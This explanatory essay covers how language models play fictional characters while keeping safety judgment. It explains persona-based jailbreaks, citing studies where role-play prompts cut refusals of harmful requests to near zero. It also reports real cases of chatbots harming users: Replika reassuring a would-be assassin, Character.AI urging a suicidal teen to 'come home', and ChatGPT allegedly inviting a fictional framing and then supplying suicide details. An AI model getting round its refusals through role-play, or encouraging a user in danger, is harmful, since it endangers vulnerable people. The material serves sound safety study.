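# How a Language Model Can Play a Fictional Character and Keep Its Safety Judgment

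## The model, the character and the fictional frame

Role-play is a common use of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A user asks the model to speak as a fictional character, and the two take turns writing a story. Most of these stories are harmless, but sometimes something real comes up in the fiction, and the model has to respond to it properly even though it is speaking as the character.

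Suppose a user has spent an hour on a pirate story, playing a deckhand called Mara while the model plays her captain. Early on, the user mentioned that they were also making dinner. During a boarding fight, Mara cuts her hand on a knife and wraps it in a rag. The user then writes, "ok the rag is soaked through, its been like 20 min and it wont stop. what does the captain say". The captain, as the model has played him so far, would tell her to pour rum on it and get back up the rigging. That line suits the story, but it would be bad advice for a user with a deep cut. The model has to decide how to reply without knowing whether Mara or the user is bleeding.

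The answer depends partly on what produces the captain's words and partly on how the user and the model have agreed, mostly implicitly, to interpret each other's words.

### How a chat model acquires its default persona

Developers first build a model that predicts the next word. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) represents this model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Given a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training on a vast body of human-written text sets these probabilities. To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

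A model at this stage, called a base model, continues documents, and if it answers a question, that is close to accidental. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

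That further training is post-training. In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers, and it picks up the question-and-answer format token by token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare whole responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then optimise the chat model towards responses that score well. This second method also pushes the model away from responses people dislike, which imitation of good examples cannot do directly. (Lambert describes a further stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has less to do with personality.)

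Developers use the same tools to shape a model's manner and values, which is called character training. Anthropic added it with its Claude 3 models. In an account Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on Claude's character, says that researchers write descriptions of traits and the model generates questions that bear on a trait, then answers them and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. Post-training as a whole produces the Assistant persona, the helpful, harmless character that a chat model presents by default. According to Lambert, public research on character training was still thin in mid-2026, so outsiders know the outline of the method much better than its side effects.

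A model's ability to play a pirate captain comes from pretraining. Pretraining text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts, and to predict all of it well, a model has to predict many kinds of speaker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Working out who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict, so several researchers have hypothesised that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas in general. On this hypothesis, post-training assembles the Assistant persona from fragments of many speakers, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the concern that the result may have values nobody intended.

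Post-training does not seem to remove a model's ability to play characters other than the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found internal directions for persona traits within the first 0.22% of one open model's pretraining, and found that post-training changed how the model expressed those traits without erasing the directions. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) reports that a trait that scores low under the default Assistant prompt may score high once a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) calls for it. This makes role-play possible, but it also means that a model's good conduct as the Assistant is weak evidence about its conduct as another character.

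There is, however, a clear and encouraging example of a model changing its voice but not its judgment, which is what the pirate story requires. Lambert reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, towards several different personalities, and gives each version's reply when asked where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, and the casual one suggested talking to a "healthcare pro", but all of them declined. One question to one small model proves little about long stories. These personalities were also installed by training, whereas the pirate captain exists only because a user asked for him.

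### Role-play without an actor underneath

Shanahan and colleagues propose that role-play describes dialogue models generally, even when nobody has asked for a story. To turn a base model into a dialogue agent, a developer places it in a turn-taking system and puts a hidden preamble before the conversation, describing a dialogue between a user and, say, a helpful AI system. The model continues this text as it would any other, and the most plausible continuation is what a speaker fitting that description would say. In their account, the agent is therefore playing the character that the preamble describes.

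The model's role can change as the conversation grows, because the preamble is short and the user's messages soon influence the model more. A user can therefore coax the agent, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a role its designers never planned. The new role depends on the conversation and on the characters in the training text. Shanahan and colleagues use two familiar characters, the rejected lover and the rogue AI, to make sense of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 professed love to users and threatened some of them with blackmail.

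"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because the model has not settled on a character in advance. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it does not have to choose an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. The paper describes the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which narrows with each new line of dialogue.

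The Assistant is also one of these characters, which creates a problem for safety. A human actor playing a pirate will stop the scene on seeing a colleague bleeding, because the actor keeps noticing and judging what happens while in the role. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is anything similar behind a base model's characters. They write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM", and that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down". If they are right, we cannot assume that a sensible Assistant is still watching while the model plays the captain, because the captain may have temporarily replaced it.

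It is uncertain how far this applies to a modern chat model. Shanahan and colleagues confined their claims to base models and said it was unclear how fine-tuning affects the metaphor. Post-training has a larger role in a more recent account, the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which pretraining supplies the many personas and post-training selects and refines the Assistant from among them. Shanahan and colleagues also offered role-play as a way to counter anthropomorphism, whereas Marks, Lindsey and Olah recommend reasoning about AI assistants in human terms as a productive method, according to *Whether, Not Which* (2026). These differences matter less for the pirate story, because both accounts count the Assistant among the characters a model can produce and both allow the conversation to change which one appears. Neither account settles how firmly post-training holds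 the Assistant in place while another character talks, which is an empirical question.

*R²A* (2026) offers a formula that helps in thinking about where things could go wrong. It writes the model's behaviour as

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q_\theta(z \mid x, p)\, P_\theta(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

Here $x$ is the task and the conversation so far, $p$ is the persona someone has requested, $z$ is the persona state that actually applies at this moment, and $\tau$ is what the model then does. The first factor covers selecting a persona state, and the second covers acting it out. The formula describes behaviour, and a model need not contain two separate parts that match it. In the case of Mara's hand, the formula separates two failures. The model might treat the message as one for the captain to answer when the Assistant should answer it. Or it might bring back the Assistant but respond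 badly, for instance by giving a page of generic first-aid advice without asking whether anyone is hurt.

### What a fictional frame does

The other half of the problem is the fictional frame, the shared understanding between the user and the model that what is said in the story is not meant literally. When the captain threatens to throw Mara overboard, both treat the threat as part of the story.

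The anthropologist Gregory Bateson worked out the basic idea after watching two young monkeys play-fight at a San Francisco zoo in 1952. Their moves were close to those of real combat, but the monkeys and any onlooker could tell that it was not combat. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) concluded that they must be exchanging a signal about their other signals, with the content "this is play". He wrote that "the playful nip denotes the bite", but not the attack that a bite would denote. Bateson called such messages metacommunicative, meaning that they indicate how the receiver should take other messages. Most of them are implicit, as when a user types "what does the captain say".

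A frame also directs attention. Bateson compared it to a picture frame, which leads viewers to attend to what is inside and to interpret it differently from the wallpaper. Much of the pleasure of fiction depends on reading this way, but it is also dangerous because a participant who does so faithfully has a reason to stop checking whether a sentence is true.

Bateson saw that frames can fail. In the Andaman Islands, peace-making ceremonies let each side strike the other, and there was always a risk that someone would mistake the ritual blows for real ones and turn the ceremony into a battle. Some games, such as the hazing of new members, are deliberately built around the question "Is this play?" Even when a frame holds, it does not block feeling. A cinema-goer who knows that the spear flying out of a 3D screen isn't real may still flinch in real terror.

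According to Bateson, the message "this is play" seems to declare everything inside the frame untrue. The less conscious part of the mind takes it that way, on Bateson's account, because it cannot tell "some" from "all", and more deliberate thought has to supply the distinction. In the pirate story, the user's message may mix fiction and fact, with a fictional captain and a real cut in the same two lines. A model that checks only whether the message is part of a story will correctly conclude that it is, but miss that the cut may be real.

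The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote a book about frames, *Frame Analysis* (1974). Zerubavel's retrospective, also titled *Frame Analysis*, lists Bateson's essay among the book's precursors and "keying" among its main themes. In keying, a set of conventions turns an activity into something patterned on it that the participants understand quite differently, as when a fight becomes a stage fight. Goffman distinguished keying from fabrication, where someone manages events so that others form a false belief about what is going on. A user who enjoys pirate stories is keying, but one who wraps a real request in a pirate story so that the model will treat it as harmless is fabricating, and the transcript can look the same in both cases.

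Goffman also observed that people often set off framed activity with conventional boundary markers, or brackets, such as a theatre's curtain. In a text role-play, the only brackets are those the participants type, and the user with the soaked rag typed none.

### Two risks and two errors

A fictional frame can hide content that does harm outside the story. A correct method for making a poison still works when a fictional alchemist recites it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that role-played actions also have real consequences if the model can send email or access a bank account, and a user who loses money is harmed even if the model was only playing a part.

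The fictional frame can also hide that a user is in danger or confused about what is real. The user with the cut hand is one example, and the user who comes to believe that the captain loves them is another. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a naive or vulnerable person who believes a dialogue agent has human desires and feelings can be emotionally manipulated. This risk is harder to catch by inspecting the model's output. "Pour rum on it" would pass any sensible filter for dangerous content, because the line is harmful only because of who may be reading it and what state they are in.

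A model can stay in the story too long, so that the captain it plays sends a person who is really injured back up the rigging. It can also break character unnecessarily, meaning that it speaks outside the story as the AI system when it doesn't need to. This second error is a form of over-refusal, the habit of declining or interrupting harmless things. It is easy to underrate because each instance does little harm. But a model that stopped at every wound to avoid missing a real one could not tell a pirate story, because the characters are hurt so often.

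Making a model more cautious in every case therefore reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling the cases apart, or its interruptions have to disrupt the story less. Bateson's essay gives an example of a minor interruption, in which two people playing canasta stop to discuss the rules and then go back to their game, perhaps with the rules changed. Tabletop and live role-players have built tools that work in much the same way. In the pirate story, the model might step outside the fiction for two sentences to ask whether the user is the one bleeding and, if so, tell them to press hard on the wound and get medical help. If the user answers that only Mara is hurt, the model can continue the story with the captain's line about the rum.

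## How a story can carry a harmful request

A chat model will very likely refuse a direct request for a poison recipe, but some models that refuse will provide it when asked to speak as a fictional alchemist. A persona-based jailbreak exploits this by assigning the model a role to obtain content it would otherwise refuse.

The harmful request usually stays in plain view. Explanations of why a role weakens the refusal have to account for that.

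### Early persona prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that gave it an alter ego without rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now". In 2023 Shah and colleagues described "persona modulation", a way to produce such attacks at scale and transfer them from one model to another. The Assistant Axis study of models' internal personas later used their dataset for testing. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, mention GUARD, a 2024 system in which several role-playing models write jailbreak prompts together. Developers have since replaced the models that the first prompts targeted, so the success of those prompts is weak evidence about current models.

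The explanations from that period have lasted better. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributed the failures of safety training to competing objectives, where training to be useful conflicts with training to be safe, and mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to situations that its safety training never covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called this account a hypothesis and considered the reasons for such failures poorly understood. In role-play, another possible cause is that the model treats the words as the character's and not its own.

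### Staying in role competes with refusing

Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* points out that they also penalise refusals of harmless instructions. "Stay in character" is a harmless instruction, so training encourages the model to obey it. If the next request in the story is harmful, staying in character and refusing call for different replies, and the model's reply depends on which tendency is stronger.

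Chowdhury and colleagues tested how much role-play reduces models' refusals of harmful requests. They took requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and gave them to four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first plainly and then inside four role-play prompts. Depending on the model and the test set, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests. Under role-play, refusal rates averaged over the four prompts ranged from 0% to 10.4%. For every model except Gemma, the role-play version also dropped a short system message that came with the plain requests, which may account for some of the fall.

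A second experiment kept the system message fixed and split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations and measured how often a model supplied the harmful content. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised that rate by an average of 53.7 percentage points, while adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

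Telling the model who it was mattered less than telling it what was going on and what to produce, which is roughly what we would expect if instructions compete with each other. But the roles in these prompts were professional or scholarly, and a vivid character built up over an hour might well add more than 12 points.

Refusals also fall when nobody is attacking the model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) put models through classic psychology experiments and found that assigning either of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with assigning none. It is unclear whether any assigned role would have done this or whether the traits of those two personas mattered. The paper suggests testing a persona that has a name but no traits, which would help settle the question.

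If staying in role competes with refusing, safety training should make models worse actors. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models played kind characters well but villains less faithfully, and struggled most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training. But poor acting doesn't make a model safe, because it could play a poisoner unconvincingly and still give a correct recipe for poison.

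### Refusals learned on plain requests

Safety training uses far less data than pretraining, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting, meaning the model learns the particular patterns in the training examples instead of the general rule. A model that learned refusal mostly from blunt one-line requests may not refuse one of those requests when it comes forty messages into a story.

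*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) reported that safety training used little multi-turn dialogue, and that testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour typically stayed within one topic. This gap is relevant to role-play, which is nearly always a long dialogue. Developers now routinely test long conversations, so the gap has probably narrowed since 2024.

If the problem is one of coverage, a model might still register that a request in a story is harmful and simply fail to act on it. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for this in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each piece of text. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and form, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a rough internal trace of harmfulness. They then compared the trace under role-play, $\delta$,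 with the trace for plain requests, $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score near 1 means that the trace is about as strong under role-play as it was without it. A score near 0 means that little of it remains in the original direction. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to keep the division stable.)

They measured this score at two places, over the words of the request and at the markers just before the reply. For AdvBench requests that a model refused when asked plainly but not under role-play, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers. When the model still refused under role-play, the score at the markers was higher, 0.26 to 0.30. The missing system message cannot fully explain this pattern, because Gemma showed it too and had no system message in either condition.

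The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests during role-play, but the distinction had much less influence at the start of the answer. To test whether this weakening matters, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at that point to restore what role-play had changed. In the best settings, the models refused every request again, but the researchers had used these same requests to work out the edit. Related edits also raised refusals on requests held back for testing. However, these edits were imprecise, and one of them raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

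This is partly good news, because a safeguard could build on the models' existing recognition of harm. But it doesn't show whether the models never learned to connect that recognition with refusal inside a story, or learned to and the role-play instructions overrode the connection.

### Treating the words as the character's

If the Assistant is only one of the characters a model plays, as Shanahan and colleagues hold, the habit of refusing may belong to the Assistant alone. In that case, a model playing an alchemist would not have the habit, because alchemists in novels do not decline to discuss poisons. It would answer a question about poisons as the alchemist would, without applying its own policy.

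*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides the closest thing to direct evidence. Researchers strengthened the internal signal for refusal as the model read a role-play prompt, which more than halved the success of persona attacks. In many of the remaining failures, the reply opened with a disclaimer and then drifted back into giving the harmful answer. The paper attributes this to the conversation re-establishing the persona as the model writes, which pulls the reply back towards compliance. Weakening a separate persona component as well helped further in one model, but much less in another.

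Chowdhury and colleagues cite Qin and colleagues (2026), who found that role-playing models sometimes comply with harmful requests even when their written reasoning identifies the danger. Qin and colleagues call this moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse themselves from their own standards.

Both observations show that a model can recognise a risk, or even begin to refuse, and still comply. They don't show that the model attributes the words to the character, because a strong instruction to stay in role would produce the same drift from disclaimer to compliance. The persona also had only a small effect in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, which counts somewhat against the attribution explanation. Of the explanations here, competition between instructions has the most direct support, and attribution to the character has the least.

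The right remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is coverage, developers should add stories to the safety training. If it is competition, they need to make clear to the model that a request to stay in character never takes priority over refusing. If models do attribute the words to the character, training the Assistant to behave well may not be enough, and the training has to cover the other characters too.

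### What developers report for current models

Recent commercial models refuse harmful requests far more reliably than the small open models in these experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports tests with single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless, meaning they did not help with the requested harm. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, 99.53% were harmless. The model refused 0.34% of harmless requests with that prompt and none without it. All these tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products.

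These rates cover harmful requests in general, not role-play in particular. For role-play, the card describes what reviewers observed when they read the transcripts. They found the model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to voice an extremist persona when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic reports a similar susceptibility to fictional and role-play framings in Claude Opus 5. In long conversations, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Reviewers did not find these problems pervasive, and the system prompt partly corrected them.

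The system prompt cut the rate of harmful responses from about 5.3% to 0.5% without any retraining, which is encouraging. A company building a role-play product on the model without this prompt should therefore not expect the lower rate unless it writes comparable safety instructions. Anthropic has since replaced this model with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the increase. The company also describes the model as significantly more robust over longer interactions. These tests were not specific to role-play either, but they show that training can still make a model much harder to jailbreak.

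### Sixteen character platforms

Many people role-play on platforms built for it, such as character.ai and JanitorAI, where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) measured the safety of 16 of the most popular platforms. They presented the study at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

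Wei and colleagues used 5,000 "attack-enhanced" questions from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. This harder subset spans 16 categories, including fraud, illegal activities, privacy and adult content. On each platform, they chose 100 of the most popular characters and 100 others at random. Every character received 50 questions, each in a fresh chat, so each platform's characters answered the full set twice. In total, 3,200 characters gave 160,000 answers.

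A separate model, MD-Judge, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. Adult content did not count against characters that were allowed to produce it. On 500 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, MD-Judge's ratings matched their labels 85% of the time. That is reliable enough for comparing large groups, but less reliable for judging one character on 50 answers.

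The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average. Ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, averaged 17.7% on the same questions. Wei and colleagues found that the rate varied by platform, from 80% on Joyland to just under 39% on LoveScape. Even LoveScape did worse than every general-purpose model, all of which stayed below 25%.

The platforms did worst on security threats, persuasion and manipulation, and illegal activities, where the median platform gave unsafe answers to around 80% of questions. They differed most from ordinary models on unfair representation of groups and on spreading misconceptions, where the median platform gave about 60% unsafe answers and the ordinary models gave almost none. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so in 46% of the relevant tests.

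Characters rarely refused outright, and most of their safe answers were safe for some other reason. On most platforms, refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers than they did for ordinary models. JanitorAI was an exception, at 28%.

### Which characters gave unsafe answers

On all 16 platforms, characters' scores differed by more than chance would produce. Even equally safe characters would have scored slightly differently, because each one received a different set of 50 questions. To find out what was associated with the differences, Wei and colleagues had a language model label each character's public profile, and compared each character's rate of unsafe answers with the average for its platform.

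| Feature of the character | Unsafe answers compared with the platform's average |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal group member, sex worker or adult content creator | more than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about 13 points higher |
| Enemy of the user | 8.2 points higher |
| Dislikes the user | 5 points higher |
| Likes the user | 1.9 points lower |
| Friend of the user | 4.2 points lower |
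| Child | 9.7 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about 10 points lower |

Race and the story's location made almost no difference, and female, male and non-binary characters scored similarly. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. Platforms might therefore worry that making characters safer would drive users away, but popularity and unsafe answers could share a cause, such as a taste for dangerous characters.

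These are all correlations, and some of the features overlap. For example, child characters are never allowed to produce adult content, and characters with that restriction tended to be safer in general.

Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify less safe characters by their features. It reached an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. They left out characters of middling safety, which makes the task easier than it would be on a live platform. The classifier scored about 0.7 at best on individual categories of harm. A platform could reasonably use such a tool to decide which characters to review first, but not to certify a character as safe.

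### The model, the fine-tuning or the role

The 47-point gap between platforms and ordinary models has at least three possible causes. A platform may run a weaker underlying model. It may have fine-tuned the model to stay in character and be less restricted, which can make it less safe as a side effect. Or the role-play itself may be responsible. Wei and colleagues compared characters on the platforms with ordinary models that weren't playing a character, so their comparison can't separate these causes.

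Every platform in the study uses role-play, yet their rates of unsafe answers differ by as much as 41 points, so something besides role-play must explain the differences. The obvious candidates are the choice of model, the fine-tuning, and each platform's own instructions and filters. The role matters too, since characters on the same platform differed in ways that matched their personalities, but most of those differences were around 10 or 15 points, well short of 47.

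Role-play could still have a large effect that is common to all characters, including kind ones. Experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues show that a role-play prompt can remove most of a model's refusals without any change to its training. However, they modelled their prompts on known jailbreaks, whereas people mostly write platform characters for entertainment. A proper test would put the same questions to one model with and without a character, before and after role-play fine-tuning. Until someone does that on the platforms' own models, the best guess is that the platforms' choices explain much of the gap and role-play adds to it.

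Users may also want some of the unsafe answers. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues present safety as a trade-off against authentic characters and creative freedom, and suggest letting users choose the level they want. This is reasonable for insults and menace, which a villain needs. It is much less convincing for criminal advice that would work, and in their paper Wei and colleagues object to criminal characters that provide it. The alchemist can frighten the apprentice with a recipe that would not work.

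## When the person behind the story is at risk

The alchemist's story is safe for any reader if the recipe in it would not work. A similar change to the story would not help the user with the soaked rag, because the danger is in the user's real situation. To reply well, the model has to judge that situation, and its main evidence is text the user wrote as part of a story.

### Five kinds of risk

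A user may voice their own distress through a character. Someone who wants to die may have Mara say that she wants to slip over the side at night. Characters in tragedies say such things all the time, so the line alone proves little, but it may be the only sign the user gives. (Telos, a test that a later section describes, measures how models handle distress inside role-play.)

A user may come to believe that the character is real, while each message still looks like part of a scene. The user then takes every affectionate reply in character as further evidence for that belief.

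A user may be planning to harm someone who may not be part of the conversation. Threats are normal in adventure stories, but a real plan usually differs by including details that also apply outside the story, such as a living target, a date or something the user has bought.

A user may be a child, and that changes which replies are acceptable throughout the conversation, even though being young isn't a danger in itself. For example, a romantic roleplay that suits an adult is wrong for a 14-year-old, even if every line is gentle. Some laws on companion chatbots also have separate rules for minors.

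Finally, a user may depend on the role-play so much that they can't stop or they give up relationships for it. This may not show in any single message, because the signs are long hours, late nights and friends the user no longer mentions. A model with access only to the current chat may miss them.

These risks often occur together, as they did in the best-documented case.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

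On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. The facts of this case are better established than those in the lawsuits below, because Chail pleaded guilty and a judge made findings after six days of psychiatric evidence. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) quotes from Chail's conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika 23 days before his arrest.

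Chail identified with the Sith, the villains of Star Wars, and told Sarai on 5 December that he was an assassin. Four days later, Sarai asked how he felt about role-play and suggested a romantic scenario. Someone reading only these messages would probably take them for a story about a dark hero and his lover.

Other messages were harder to read as fiction. Chail wrote that he was testing a way to hide his scent, that he had heard voices in radio static, and that he would probably die achieving his purpose. He asked Sarai whether she thought he was mad or delusional. On 17 December he named the Queen, a living person, as his target. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so the chat may have been the only place anyone could have read the plan.

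Sarai's replies both encouraged and discouraged him. She said she did not think he was mad or delusional, and when he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, she assured him it would be all right. But when he said he expected to die, she replied that she wanted to prevent it and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve she said she would never let him die the next day, yet agreed that they would be united in death.

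The app also broke character once, or came close to it. On 18 December, Chail wrote that Sarai loved him only because of her programming. She answered that she was an AI, "a robot through and through". The next day she told him their love was real. One of the psychiatrists, Dr Hafferty, argued that Chail sometimes tested reality in this way but did not accept the results, and Hilliard saw merit in that argument. Admitting to being an AI probably does little good if the character takes it back a day later.

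It is less clear how much the chatbot contributed to the crime. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic, but also thought the supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. Chail did not get the idea from Sarai, though. Hilliard found that he had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and he had bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika.

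Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police that he gave up because he remembered her saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this explanation. This is only one man's account of his motives, but it suggests that a model may be able to help a user while staying in character. Relying on this would be unwise, since the same character had encouraged him to go early.

Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody and five more on licence, and ordered that he stay in a secure hospital until well enough for prison. He also found that Chail was delusional in believing he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. Only Chail was prosecuted, so Replika's maker had no claim to answer.

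OpenAI has answered such a claim in a case that did not involve role-play. After the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A company holding messages like Chail's would find it harder to argue that it could not have known, though it could still say that nobody had read them.

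### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long use of Character.AI. In 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. She blamed his death on his interactions with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. She also alleged that he had become addicted to the app, according to a commentary by the think tank AEI. Her allegations combine three of the risks above: the user was a child, he depended on the role-play, and he was in distress.

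FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reports that, according to the legal filings, Setzer died moments after the chatbot sent him a message professing love and urging him to come home. Such a message is ordinary in a romance, but to a user who thinks of death as a way to reach the character, it is an invitation to die. Chail had also talked about meeting Sarai after death. A filter that searches replies for references to self-harm would not flag the message, so the warning has to come from what the user said earlier.

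Character Technologies said it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide an "engaging and safe" space, the Free Speech Center reported. In court, the company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it.

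Legal Newsline reported that Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the decision to encourage more such suits. FIRE called Conway's free-speech analysis cursory.

The ruling addressed whether the claims could proceed, not whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. No court will decide that in this case, because Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026.

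### Adam Raine and the claim of a character

Fiction appears only briefly in the complaint over Adam Raine's death. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI. Most of what follows comes from their complaint (Raine and Raine, *First Amended Complaint*), and no court has tested it.

The parents allege that in March 2025 their son asked ChatGPT about suicide methods, and that ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle" and said it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, it first resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and answered. His parents argue that he learned from the earlier offer how to get around the safeguards.

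On his parents' account, this fiction did little to hide his risk. By 10 March he had told ChatGPT that he often fantasised about killing himself and had taken steps towards it. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content over the months he used ChatGPT, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. If the quoted exchanges are accurate, ChatGPT gave more weight to one short remark about a character than to what he had said about himself outside any story. A novelist might well make the same remark, but most would not have spent the previous weeks describing their own suicidal thoughts.

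ChatGPT was responding as the Assistant in these exchanges, not playing a character, and it accepted a fictional purpose as a reason to answer. So the possibility discussed in the previous section, that a role displaces the Assistant's habit of refusing, can't explain this failure.

His parents also describe a clear safety signal, meaning something a participant says or does to show a real limit, discomfort or danger. According to them, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. They allege that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. Recognizing the danger in his message did not require deciding whether it was fiction, so a better detector of fictional framing would not have helped.

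OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court filing, it wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In a public statement that LexisNexis quotes, the company called the complaint's extracts selective and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't judge how representative the extracts are.

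The 100 referrals and the harmful answers could both be real, since the complaint itself describes ChatGPT suggesting help and then continuing the harmful conversation. The referrals are relevant to what caused his death, but they don't show that the answers that followed were safe.

A San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 others at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. A judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. OpenAI has announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against the company on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard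 and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. It was the first suit by a US state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the product encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation, and that some characters presented themselves as therapists or doctors while giving minors mental health advice. It also quotes the company's description of its characters as "good at pretending to be real".

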